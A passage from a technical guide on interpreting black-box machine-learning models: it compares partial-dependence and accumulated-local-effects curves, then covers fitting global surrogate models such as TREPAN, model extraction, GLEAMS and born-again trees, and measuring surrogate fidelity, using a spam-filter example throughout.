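The evidence from real data is weaker. In the bicycle model, the ALE curve for "feeling temperature", which allows for humidity and wind, rises to a peak at about 26°C and then falls. The PD curve for the same network keeps rising above 40°C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense, but a network can learn an implausible relationship, and one reason to draw the plot is to find out whether it has. A better argument for the ALE curve is that PD uses unrealistic combinations of inputs, such as a feeling temperature of 40°C with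 the actual temperature of a January night. The network also has actual temperature as an input, so even the ALE curve probably shows only part of its response to heat.

Each stretch of an ALE curve describes the rows in that range, and the accumulated curve is a convenient way of joining the stretches. Readers misuse the curve if they expect it to show how one message's log-odds would change as its number of links went from 0 to 20. Apley and Zhu reject this reading even for an additive f, because the imagined message would leave the region where there are data.

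### The case for partial dependence

A PD curve is easier to interpret than an ALE curve. The gap between two points on a PD curve is the average change in output when the analyst changes the input from one value to the other in every row. The gap between two distant points on an ALE curve is the sum of changes measured on different rows at each step, so it may not match the change for any row.

PD and ALE curves can also differ when a model multiplies correlated inputs. Suppose an insurer's model multiplies a factor for mileage by a factor for engine size, f = x1x2, and that x1 and x2 are again always equal, now running from 0 to 1. Each driver's ICE curve for x1 is a straight line with slope x2. The PD curve is also straight, with a slope of one half. The ALE curve is x1²/2, which bends upwards because drivers with high x1 also have high x2 and therefore steeper lines. An analyst reading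 the ALE curve would wrongly conclude that the insurer charges a driver more and more for each extra mile.

Apley and Zhu acknowledge that when f is a product, PD recovers the shape of a factor under any correlation, while ALE does so only if the inputs are independent. They doubt that this counts against ALE. In their example, f = x1x2 and the two inputs are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The PD curve for x1 is flat, and the ALE curve is ρ(x1² − 1)/2. They consider the debate "largely academic", because nobody should read one-way curves alone when the interaction is strong. That is reasonable for an analyst who has every plot, but less so for a regulator who receives one curve per variable. The ALE curve also turns upside down when ρ changes from positive to negative, although f stays the same. An analyst who knows that f is a product of positive factors can avoid the dispute by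 plotting the logarithm of f, which is additive.

PD also handles categories more easily. ALE measures changes between neighbouring values, so it requires an order even for categories that have no natural one, such as countries or message languages. Apley and Zhu give a method for choosing the order, but the shape of the curve still depends on which order is used.

Finally, analysts sometimes want to know what f does with unusual inputs. Spammers can write messages unlike any in the reference data, so an operator worried about them has good reason to test the filter on such messages. ALE leaves out these unusual combinations of input values by design.

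### When the correlation is very strong

ALE reduces extrapolation but doesn't eliminate it. In the table above, the first row has x2 = −0.75, and the analyst queries the model with that x2 at x1 = −1 and x1 = −0.5. Neither combination occurs in the data. The queries differ from the real rows by at most the width of one interval, which is harmless if x1 normally varies by more than that among rows with the same x2. If it varies by much less, ALE extrapolates as PD does, but on a smaller scale. Narrower intervals help, but each one then holds fewer rows, so the averages become noisier.

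When two inputs are always equal, ALE can mislead however narrow its intervals are. The model x1² + 100(x1 − x2) returns x1² on every real row, but its ALE curve for x1 is x² + 100x and its curve for x2 is −100x. An analyst would report two large, opposite effects that cancel in every real prediction. A model trained on near-duplicate inputs could easily contain similar terms, since the training data barely constrain how it splits an effect between those inputs.

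It's better to treat duplicate inputs as one input and move them together. For all three models, setting x1 = x2 = x and varying x gives the same parabola. The analyst can no longer tell which of the two inputs f uses, but this makes no difference to the prediction for any real row.

### Errors from sampling and from training

Analysts calculate both curves from a limited number of rows, often for a model that would have turned out differently on another training sample. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare the estimated curve with the curve of the true function that generated the data. At each point, the expected squared error is

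(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the difference that would remain after averaging over many retrained models, each with unlimited reference data. It comes from systematic errors in what the models learn.
- Estimation bias is the systematic difference between the curve calculated from a finite number of rows and the same model's own curve. PD has none if the rows played no part in training. ALE can have some because the intervals have a finite width or contain no rows.
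- Model variance is the amount by which the curve changes when the model is retrained on a new sample.
- Estimation variance is the amount by which it changes when the model stays the same and the analyst draws new reference rows.

The estimation variance of a PD curve at a given point is the variance of the ICE curves there, divided by the number of rows, n. After centring, only differences in the shape of the ICE curves contribute, so the variance is zero for an input without interactions. For an ALE curve, the main term of the variance is a sum over the intervals from the left end up to the given point. Each interval contributes the variance of the prediction differences within it, divided by the number of rows it contains.

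An ALE curve can have a much larger standard error than a PD curve computed from the same data. Suppose 10,000 messages fall into 100 intervals of 100 each. If the differences within each interval have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of 0.02. Across the 100 intervals the variances add up to 100 × 0.02² = 0.04, so the uncentred ALE curve has a standard error of 0.2 at its right-hand end. Even if the centred ICE curves have a standard deviation as large as 2 at some point, the PD curve has a standard error of only 0.02 there.

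Heiß and colleagues checked their analysis on three kinds of simulated data, only one of which has correlated inputs. In that one, the outcome is x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2 plus noise, x1 and x2 are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and two other inputs have no effect on it. They fitted both a generalised additive model (GAM), here a sum of smooth curves and smooth two-input surfaces, and a gradient-boosted tree model, using XGBoost. They tuned one version of each model properly and deliberately overfitted another. They used samples of 1,250 and 10,000 rows and repeated every combination 30 times.

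They also compared three ways to choose the rows for the curves. In the first, they trained the model on the whole sample and drew the curve from the same rows. In the second, they trained it on 80% of the sample and drew the curve from the other 20%. In the third, five-fold cross-validation, they trained five models, each on four fifths of the sample, drew each model's curve from the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves.

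The table gives the mean squared error for x1 in the correlated setting, with 1,250 rows and properly tuned models. For comparison, the true PD curve for x1 is a straight line with a variance of about 1 over the grid.

| Model and curve | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, PD | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| GAM, ALE | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
| XGBoost, PD | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
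| XGBoost, ALE | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

The PD curve for XGBoost is far worse than the others. Nearly all of its error is bias, about 0.29 of the 0.3008 on held-out rows. Heiß and colleagues prove that with held-out rows this bias equals the model's own bias, averaged over all values of the other inputs, including those that never occur together with the given x1, so extrapolation is the likely cause. The GAM has the right form for this function and continues sensibly into the gaps, whereas trees don't. Increasing the data to 10,000 rows only reduced the PD curve's held-out error to 0.1802, while the ALE error dropped to 0.0054. The PD and ALE errors are measured against different true curves, but these have similar scales, so the errors can be meaningfully compared.

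ALE did badly where the model was jagged and rows were scarce. For the overfitted XGBoost model with 250 held-out rows, or two to three per interval, ALE's error for x2 was 0.6017, compared with 0.3888 for PD.

Practitioners disagree about whether to draw these curves from training rows or held-out rows, since a model may behave unusually on rows it has memorised. Heiß and colleagues found that using training rows added negligible bias in all three settings, even for overfitted models, and that the number of rows mattered far more. They conclude that training rows are safe and often preferable. Cross-validation is a good alternative for models that overfit, because averaging five curves reduces the model variance. For the overfitted XGBoost model, it cut the total variance of the PD curve for x1 from 0.0817 to 0.0505. They note that their experiments cover only two model types and at most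 seven inputs, so the conclusion about training rows may not extend to large systems.

A separate experiment used the true functions instead of models to calculate the curves, with between 10 and a million rows. For an input with interactions, the PD error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows. For an input without interactions, the centred PD curve was accurate at every sample size, but the ALE curve became accurate only once there were as many rows as intervals.

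When an analyst audits a fixed black box f, the only sources of error in the estimated curve are estimation bias and estimation variance. The auditor wants the curve of f itself, so anything f has learned wrongly is part of the answer, and what a retrained f would do is irrelevant. Cross-validation doesn't help because the models it fits to subsets of the data are different from f.

By this standard the ranking reverses. For the tuned XGBoost model on held-out rows, the estimation variance for x1 was 0.0004 for PD and 0.0140 for ALE. For the overfitted model it was 0.0020 for PD and 0.4923 for ALE. These figures exclude the bias from the width of the ALE intervals, which the experiment was designed to remove. An auditor can therefore measure a PD curve quite precisely with a few hundred rows, and the greater concern is how many of the averaged outputs belong to impossible rows. An ALE curve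 needs either thousands of rows or a smaller number of intervals. Redrawing the rows at random and recalculating the curve shows how stable it is, and requires no new queries if the interval edges stay fixed.

### When rows influence one another

All of these calculations assume that f scores each row separately. Graph neural networks break this assumption because they build each node's embedding partly from the features of the nodes linked to it, as when papers are linked by citations. If the analyst changes many nodes at once, as the ALE algorithm normally does, changes to some nodes will affect the outputs of others.

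Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025), in *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction*, compared an exact and an approximate method of computing accumulated local effects for networks that predict whether two nodes are linked. The exact method changes one node at a time and keeps the rest of the graph fixed. The approximate method changes all the sampled nodes in an interval together, which is much faster. They used two types of two-layer network on two graphs. In a graph of 159,734 papers on artificial intelligence, they studied the effect of the share of a paper's authors who work for large technology companies. In a graph of about 1.7 million points in the blood vessels of a mouse brain, they studied the effect of a point's vertical position.

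The averaged curves from the two methods were mostly similar. They differed significantly for one of the four combinations of network and graph under a chi-squared test, and for none under a permutation test. Single runs of the approximate method varied more. Kaczyńska and colleagues conclude that analysts short of time can ignore the influence between nodes, but add that a non-significant result doesn't prove the curves are the same.

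Results on their synthetic graph, where the true effect was known to be a straight line, are a reason for more caution. The approximate method's error grew substantially as they changed more nodes at once, while the exact method's error did not. Tests with two to five layers showed no clear trend with depth, although the problem might be expected to worsen in deeper networks because information travels further in them. For a two-layer network, a sensible compromise would be to change nodes in batches whose members are more than two links apart, so that they can't affect one another's embeddings. PD would need the same precaution.

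On the brain graph, the exact curves also differed between the two types of network. One type predicted more links at higher positions and the other predicted fewer. Both were about equally accurate, so neither curve can be taken as a fact about the brain.

### Choosing between PD and ALE

Before choosing between PD and ALE, the analyst should plot the input against each of the others and look for empty regions that a PD curve would cross. If there are none, PD with its ICE curves is the better choice because it needs little extrapolation, the PD curve is easier to interpret, and the ICE curves show how individual rows differ. The ALE curve may still have a different shape if the inputs are correlated and f contains an interaction.

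If there are empty regions, ALE is better for finding out how f treats the inputs it actually receives, or for learning about the world through f, provided every interval holds a reasonable number of rows. PD is better for finding out what f would do with any input someone might send. It is also the natural choice for unordered categories. Input variables that are nearly copies of each other should move together under either method.

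An analyst who can run enough queries should draw both the partial-dependence and ALE curves for any strongly correlated input. If the curves have the same shape, either will do. If they differ by more than sampling error, f contains an interaction. ICE curves with a dot at each row's real value help to show whether the interaction affects real rows or only invented ones. If it affects real rows, the analyst should split the data into regions or draw a two-way plot. If it appears only far from the dots, the analyst should report the ALE curve to people who want to know how the system treats its users.

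## How to fit a global surrogate

PD and ALE curves show the effect of one or two inputs at a time. To see how all the inputs work together, an analyst can fit a global surrogate, a readable model g that approximates the black box f over its whole input range.

### The procedure and its objective

1. Choose the rows on which g should imitate f. These can be reference data, newly generated rows, or both.
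2. Query f on every row and record the outputs.
3. Fit g to these outputs, not to any true labels that came with the rows.
4. Measure fidelity on fresh rows that the analyst didn't use for fitting.
5. Simplify g, for example by removing a split that makes little difference, and measure fidelity again.

The third step is easy to get wrong because data files usually contain a column of true labels, and the software will accept it as the target without raising an error.

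Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the objective as a sum of two terms. The analyst looks for the g, within a chosen class of readable models, that minimises

L(g, f) + λ × R(g)

L is the disagreement between g and f, such as the average squared difference between their outputs or the share of rows they classify differently. R is the complexity of g, such as its number of leaves, rules or non-zero weights. The constant λ is how much extra disagreement the analyst will accept to remove one leaf. Burkart and Huber leave out the penalty and keep g readable by capping its size. A fixed limit is easier to explain, but it can keep splits that contribute almost nothing.

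### A worked example

Suppose the messaging service's filter uses only two inputs, the number of links in a message (0 to 3) and whether the sender is new (1) or known (0). Its log-odds of blocking the message are

f = −1.5 + links + 2 × links × new

The inputs interact, since each link adds 1 to the log-odds for a known sender and 3 for a new one. The filter blocks a message when the log-odds are above 0. The eight possible combinations of inputs are equally common.

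| | 0 links | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known sender | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| New sender | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The analyst fits a tree of depth two with CART, the standard algorithm for growing decision trees. CART tries every possible split, keeps the one that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors, and repeats this within each resulting group. Each leaf predicts the black-box model's average output for its rows.

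The mean of the eight outputs is 1.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 68. Splitting on the sender would leave an error of 50, while splitting between one link and two leaves 36, the lowest available. Among messages with at most one link, a further split between none and one reduces the error from 6 to 2. Among those with two or three links, a split on the sender reduces it from 30 to 5. The finished tree has four leaves:

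- no links: −1.5
- one link: 0.5
- two or three links, known sender: 1
- two or three links, new sender: 6

The remaining error is 7, so R² is 1 − 7/68, or about 0.90, which means the tree reproduces about 90% of the variance in f's outputs. The tree matches f's decision on seven of the eight inputs, or 87.5%. The exception is a message with one link from a known sender, which f allows and the tree blocks. The tree can't be tested on fresh rows because these eight inputs are the only ones that exist.

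*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, also defines fidelity for each leaf as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same class as the leaf. In this example, fidelity is 50% for the leaf with one link and 100% for the other three, so a reader can see which part of the tree to distrust.

Whether to keep the fourth leaf depends on the penalty λ. Let L be the share of variance that the tree fails to reproduce and R the number of leaves. Separating messages with no links from those with one raises R by one and lowers L by 4/68, or about 0.06. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per leaf, that reduction is too small to justify the split, so the analyst would merge the two leaves. R² drops to 0.84, but the smaller tree still matches seven of the eight decisions.

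### Scores or classes

The tree above approximates the filter's scores. A tree of the same depth can reproduce its decisions perfectly by splitting on the sender first, then allowing at most one link from known senders and none from new ones. Squared error gives a lot of weight to the difference between scores of 4.5 and 7.5, even though f blocks the message either way, so CART produced a different tree. An analyst who only wants to explain decisions should therefore consider fitting the tree to classes instead of scores.

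Scores give more information per query than classes, so the analyst needs fewer rows to find an effect. They also avoid the problem described earlier, where classes can hide an input that steadily influences every message.

### Which inputs to query

The advantage of real rows is that they are the inputs f actually receives, but the number in each node falls quickly as a tree grows. A balanced tree of depth five divides 1,000 rows among 32 leaves, about 31 in each, and the next split may reflect only chance patterns in those 31 rows. Resampling whole rows doesn't help, because f returns the same output for the same row every time.

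An analyst can make new rows by replacing some of the values in one row with values from another, or by drawing every value from an estimated distribution. This provides as many queries as the budget allows. But it can produce impossible combinations, as PD does when inputs are correlated, and the surrogate then uses some of its few splits to imitate outputs that no user will see. Burkart and Huber accept either the training data or a generated sample, provided the sample represents the input distribution well enough. If f takes whole messages as input, producing such a sample is difficult because the analyst has to write plausible text.

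A reasonable compromise is to fit the surrogate on generated rows and measure its fidelity on real ones. Any bad generated rows then lower the measured fidelity, so the analyst finds out about them.

### How TREPAN generates queries

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to avoid choosing deep splits based on very few rows. Before it splits a node or gives it a class, the algorithm counts the training rows that reach the node and, if there are fewer than a set minimum, generates enough new rows to reach it. It draws each input from a distribution estimated on the training data, subject to the conditions on the path from the root. For example, every row generated at a node below "more than two links" and "new sender" satisfies both conditions. The network then classifies the new rows.

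TREPAN draws each input separately, so the generated rows don't preserve correlations between inputs. It partly corrects for this by re-estimating the distributions from the training rows that reach a node.

To choose which node to expand next, TREPAN multiplies the share of rows that reach each candidate node by the share of those rows for which the current tree's prediction differs from the network's, then picks the node with the largest product. An analyst who stops the algorithm early therefore gets a tree that has already addressed the largest disagreements the algorithm found.

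As State and colleagues note, TREPAN uses m-of-n splits, which test whether at least m out of n conditions hold. These splits can make a tree much smaller, though each one is harder to read. For example, if a filter blocks any message with at least three of five warning signs, TREPAN can express this rule in one split, while a tree that tests one sign at a time needs 20 leaves.

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) points out that TREPAN needs access to the training data, so an outside auditor may have to substitute other reference data.

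### Model extraction

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate queries in a similar way, but with a more detailed model of the inputs:

1. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training rows. Each component of the mixture is a cluster with its own centre and spread for every input.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. For each leaf, draw n new rows that satisfy the conditions on its path, and query f on them.
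4. Use these rows to estimate the best split of each leaf, and carry out the split with the largest gain.
5. Repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size.

The gain is the reduction in Gini impurity, weighted by the probability that a row reaches the leaf. Gini impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so it is 0 when all the rows in a leaf have the same class.

The conditions on a path form a box, with at most one lower and one upper limit for each input. For each component, the program calculates the probability that a row drawn from it falls inside the box and multiplies that by the component's weight. It picks a component with probability proportional to the result, then draws each input from that component's normal distribution, cut off at the edges of the box.

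Suppose 90% of messages belong to a component in which a measurement x has a mean of 0, and 10% to one in which x has a mean of 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. At a node with the condition x > 2, the larger component contributes 0.9 × 0.023 = 0.021 and the smaller one 0.1 × 0.977 = 0.098. About 83% of the new rows should therefore come from the smaller component, and every row the program draws is usable.

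Breiman and Shang's earlier "born-again" trees used rejection sampling, which draws rows from the whole input space and discards those that don't reach a given node. If one row in 500 reaches the node, collecting 1,000 rows takes about half a million draws. Bastani and colleagues found that this method couldn't generate many new rows for the deeper levels of a tree. They also found that born-again trees had lower fidelity than their own trees at every size they tried, on both of their main test problems.

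They also compared model extraction with CART trees fitted to f's outputs on the training rows alone. Model extraction had higher fidelity on all 12 problems, but the margin varied widely. For classifiers, they measured fidelity by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For a random forest trained on the records of 97 prostate cancer patients, model extraction scored 0.900 and CART scored 0.818. For a forest that classified skin diseases, the scores were 0.970 and 0.967.

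Surrogates with similar fidelity can perform very differently. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted 31-node trees from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tree agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, their tree earned an estimated reward of 190.0 and the CART tree only 35.6, compared with 200.0 for the controller. A seven-node tree still earned 152.3. It moved the cart to the right when both the velocity and the angle of the pole were above certain limits, and to the left otherwise.

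Bastani and colleagues prove that as n grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same greedy algorithm would build with unlimited queries. Because its size is limited, that tree may still be a poor imitation of f.

The method also assumes that the inputs are independent within each component, so it captures correlations only through differences between components. If there are few components and the inputs are strongly correlated, many of the generated rows could be unrealistic. Drawing 1,000 rows at each node of a 31-node tree takes 31,000 queries.

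### Which kind of readable model

How closely a surrogate can fit the small filter depends heavily on the class of model. The table gives the best fit to the filter's eight outputs from each of four classes.

| Surrogate | What the reader sees | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | −3 + 2 × links + 3 × new | 0.85 |
| Tree of depth two | Four leaves, each with one value | 0.90 |
| Additive model plus one interaction | −1.5 + links + 2 × links × new | 1 |
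| Tree with a linear model in each leaf | Known sender: −1.5 + links. New sender: −1.5 + 3 × links | 1 |

A linear model is the easiest to read, with one weight for each input. In this case it would mislead readers into concluding that each link adds 2 to the log-odds, which is not true for any sender.

An additive model replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve, and it suits smooth effects. It can also include surfaces for a few interacting pairs of inputs. The analyst has to choose the pairs, and the H statistic described earlier helps. The model can't capture interactions among three or more inputs unless the analyst adds terms for them, and those terms are hard to plot.

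Trees capture interactions without anyone having to specify them in advance, and they show which groups of inputs f treats differently. They fit gradual trends poorly because they can only approximate them in steps. If the filter's log-odds rose steadily with message length, a tree would need many leaves to approximate the rise closely.

A rule list is a sequence of "if … then … else if …" statements, in which the first matching rule decides the output. Rule lists work well when some conditions override everything else, as when a filter blocks every message from a banned sender. Rules near the bottom are harder to understand because they apply only when none of the rules above them match. In the tests by Bastani and colleagues, 31-node trees had considerably higher fidelity than rule lists on both main problems. They suspect this was partly because their rule-list software required them to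 divide continuous inputs into bins. They also asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions using the surrogates. The students did as well or better with the trees, though managers or regulators might not.

### GLEAMS

Visani and colleagues' method, GLEAMS, produces a tree with a linear model in each leaf. It assumes that every input is continuous and has a known range, so the possible inputs form a box. It spreads points through the box using a Sobol sequence, which fills space more evenly than random draws, then queries f once at each point and nowhere else.

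The program then fits a linear model to all the points by least squares. If R² is above 0.95, it stops. Otherwise it divides the box in two and repeats the process in each part, until the linear models fit well or too few points remain.

To choose a split, the program sorts the points by one input and adds up the linear model's errors in that order, weighting each error by the point's input values. If one linear model fits the whole box, positive and negative errors roughly cancel, and the running total stays near zero. If the slope changes somewhere, the total drifts away from zero before returning. The program does this for every input and splits at the point where a total is farthest from zero.

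The coefficients in a leaf show how f responds to each input in that part of the box, and the leaf's edges show where this description applies. To measure an input's global importance, Visani and colleagues average the absolute values of its coefficients over all the leaves, weighted by volume. Taking absolute values prevents opposite slopes from canceling, as they do in a PD curve. But a coefficient depends on the units of its input, so length looks a thousand times as important when measured in thousands of characters as when measured in characters. The inputs therefore need to be on a common scale before they are compared.

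GLEAMS almost perfectly recovered two artificial piecewise-linear functions, but did less well on real data as the number of inputs grew. Visani and colleagues checked whether the inputs with the largest coefficients also changed the prediction most when varied within the leaf. For neural networks, the average rank correlation was 0.77 on wine data, −0.19 on house prices and 0.01 on Parkinson's disease data. Importance scores based on PD reached 0.84, 0.83 and 0.49, though the comparison favours PD because it measures something close to this change in prediction. Visani and colleagues expect more query points to help, but didn't have time to test this.

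Spreading query points evenly over the box also gives heavy weight to unusual inputs. If messages can contain up to 200 links, half of the query points will have more than 100, although hardly any real message does. The surrogate may then describe in detail how f handles link-filled messages but treat nearly all ordinary messages as one group.

### Exact trees from tree ensembles

Vidal and Ferry cite Cynthia Rudin, a critic of after-the-fact explanations, who warns that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error. If f is a tree ensemble, an exact surrogate can avoid the error. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) quotes Breiman and Shang's original problem, which was to find the tree that best represents f for a given distribution of inputs. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) instead looks for the smallest single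 tree that gives the same class as the ensemble for every possible input. Its algorithm needs access to the thresholds inside the ensemble, not just the outputs.

It works as follows:

1. Collect every threshold that any tree applies to each input. Together, the thresholds cut the input space into a grid of cells. The ensemble's class is constant within a cell, because no tree has a threshold there.
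2. Take a block of neighbouring cells, starting with the whole grid. If all its cells have the same class, a single leaf is enough.
3. Otherwise, consider the thresholds that cut the block in two, solve both parts in the same way, and keep the split that gives the smallest tree.
4. Store the answer for each block, because the same block comes up many times.

The number of possible blocks grows very quickly with the number of inputs and thresholds. Ten inputs with five thresholds each give 6¹⁰ cells, or about 60 million, and about 17 trillion possible blocks. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble is NP-hard. Their program uses bounds to skip most of the blocks.

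They tested it on random forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three, after dividing continuous inputs into ten levels. The table shows the average number of leaves.

| Data set | Whole forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
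| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |

A person could read the exact tree for pulsars, which has about 12 leaves. The exact tree for breast cancer has 890 leaves, which is too many to read, and it is longer than the forest itself.

On the breast cancer data, finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes on average, and finding the shallowest tree took 39 seconds. Neither search took more than 18 seconds on any other data set. Computing time rose exponentially with the number of inputs and much less with the number of trees. A faster version of the program chooses each split from a sample of 1,000 cells, then uses a solver to prove that every leaf contains only one class. Its trees are still exact, but on average they were 23% deeper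 than the shallowest possible tree and had 20% more leaves than necessary. This version took less than a minute on a data set with 50 inputs.

Many leaves of an exact tree cover inputs that don't occur, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training rows on one side, which produced the last column of the table. The pruned trees agree with the forest on all the training rows but may disagree with it on other rows. Their average accuracy on new rows fell only from 0.804 to 0.803, so they still classify about as well, but accuracy doesn't measure fidelity, which is how often they agree with the forests. On the breast cancer data accuracy fell from 0.953 to 0.946, so the pruned trees and the forests must have disagreed on some of those rows.

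As a middle ground between exact and approximate surrogates, Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring the surrogate to match the black box's predictions only in plausible regions of the input space, such as those that contain data. An insurer could then tell a regulator exactly where the two are guaranteed to agree, which is more useful than an average fidelity.

The forests in these tests were tiny compared with pricing models that contain thousands of trees. Vidal and colleagues also think exact conversion is generally impossible for neural networks. The full version of the messaging filter, which starts with an encoder, would therefore need an approximate surrogate.

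### Optimal-tree solvers

CART never revises a split, which can lower fidelity even when the analyst has all the data. Suppose the analyst fits a tree of depth two to the small filter's decisions instead of its scores. CART first splits the messages by whether they have more than one link, because this leaves an average Gini impurity of 0.19, compared with 0.44 for splitting on the sender. But no second split can then sort the remaining messages correctly, so the tree matches only seven of the eight decisions, while the tree that starts with the sender matches all eight.

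An optimal-tree solver would find the better tree, because it searches all trees up to a given size and proves that no other tree scores better on the objective. Vidal and Ferry describe two main approaches. One writes the whole tree as equations and inequalities, with yes-or-no variables for the input that each node tests, and passes them to a general-purpose solver. The other breaks the problem into smaller trees, stores their solutions, and discards any branch of the search that can't beat the best tree so far. Some newer programs can return a good tree before the search has finished. One of them, SPLIT, optimises only the upper levels and uses greedy splits near the leaves.

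Several studies in the survey report that optimal trees are a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. Those trees predict true labels, but Vidal and Ferry say the same solvers could fit surrogates if the analyst replaced the labels with f's outputs. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how much fidelity would improve. The benefit is probably largest for very small trees, where one wasted split is a large share of the splits available. The methods that store partial solutions become slow when there are many inputs or possible thresholds, so an analyst may have to select inputs or bin them first.

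Solvers also let the analyst constrain the surrogate, for example by setting a maximum depth or requiring that its output never fall as the number of links rises. The second kind of constraint makes a tree easier to understand, but it is risky in an audit because if f becomes more lenient towards messages with very many links, the surrogate can't show it.

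## How to check that a surrogate is faithful

The depth-two tree reproduced 90% of the variance in the small filter's outputs and matched seven of its eight decisions. Both figures measure fidelity, which compares only the two models' outputs. A faithful surrogate must also depend on the same inputs in the same way as the black box, so high fidelity is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it.

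### Three measures of fidelity

The analyst takes n test rows that played no part in fitting the surrogate g, queries f and g on each, and computes one or more of the following:

- R² = 1 − Σ [f(xi) − g(xi)]² / Σ [f(xi) − m]², where m is the mean output of f on these rows
- Mean absolute difference = (1/n) × Σ |f(xi) − g(xi)|
- Class agreement = the share of rows to which f and g give the same class

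R² is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one that does no better than always returning m, and negative for one that does worse. It measures the errors relative to the spread of f's outputs, so the same errors give a higher R² when those outputs vary more. Some papers instead report the squared correlation, r², which is unaffected by a constant offset or change of scale. A surrogate that returned 2f + 3 would therefore have an r² of 1 even though nearly all its outputs were wrong.

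The mean absolute difference is in the units of the output, so a reader has to know the output's scale to judge whether 0.1 is a lot. It is also the same for an error of 0.06 on every row as for an error of 1 on 6% of rows. Since R² and the mean absolute difference have different weaknesses, it makes sense to report both. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) does this for its surrogates, which have an average R² of 0.976 and an average mean absolute difference of 0.126.

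Class agreement is the easiest measure to explain, but also the easiest to inflate. If a filter blocks 2% of messages, a surrogate that never blocks anything agrees with it 98% of the time. The analyst should therefore state the agreement that a constant answer would get, and report agreement separately for messages the filter blocks and messages it allows. The surrogate that never blocks would score 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

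An auditor who wants one particular number from the surrogate should check that number directly. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) does this for a surrogate of a language-model classifier, checking the difference in AUC between groups. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The surrogate's estimate of the difference came close to the black box's only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. That surrogate was itself a language model, so a short decision tree might need more queries or never come as close.

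### How a high R² hides a subgroup

Suppose the messaging filter adds 1 to the log-odds of every message in German, and German messages are 6% of the traffic. A surrogate reproduces everything else about the filter perfectly but misses this shift. If the analyst fitted it by least squares, it spreads the missing amount over all messages, so its outputs are 0.94 too low for German messages and 0.06 too high for the rest. The mean squared error is

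0.06 × 0.94² + 0.94 × 0.06² = 0.0564

If the filter's log-odds have a variance of 1.5, R² is 1 − 0.0564/1.5, or about 0.96. The mean absolute difference is 0.11. Most analysts would accept these figures, yet the surrogate omits a rule that multiplies the odds of blocking a German message by 2.7. A message with a 50% chance of being blocked in English would have a 73% chance in German.

In general, a surrogate that misses a shift of size δ in a share p of the rows loses p(1 − p)δ² divided by the variance of f from its R². With the same variance of 1.5, a surrogate with an R² of 0.99 could still miss a shift of one unit in 1.5% of messages, or of three units in about one message in 600.

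The German messages stand out when the analyst reports the average signed difference, g − f, for each group. It is −0.94 for German messages and 0.06 for the others. The gap between these figures, one unit, is how much the surrogate understates the difference in how the filter treats the two groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the corresponding result for differences in average predictions between two groups. An auditor who uses a surrogate to look for discrimination therefore needs its average signed error to be equal across groups, which overall fidelity doesn't guarantee.

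Balagopalan and colleagues also define a worst-group gap, which is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity in the group where it is lowest. They fitted additive models and sparse trees to two kinds of black box on four data sets. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the worst group's class agreement was within 1.5 percentage points of the average. But for a neural network that predicted whether law students, grouped by race, would pass the bar exam, the worst group's agreement was 13.5 points below average with the additive model and 11.5 points below with the tree.

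Their results also show that class agreement can hide a gap in fidelity between groups. For a logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care, the tree's class agreement differed by 1.2 points between men and women, but its AUC, measured against the black box's classes, differed by 8.1 points. The classes in this data set are very unequal in size, so a surrogate can agree with the black box on most patients while ranking them poorly.

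Checking only the smallest group isn't enough, because the surrogate was sometimes least faithful for a larger group. There is also no dependable fix. When Balagopalan and colleagues rebalanced the rows used to fit the trees so that every group was the same size, the gap in fidelity between groups changed little for most data sets and grew considerably in one case.

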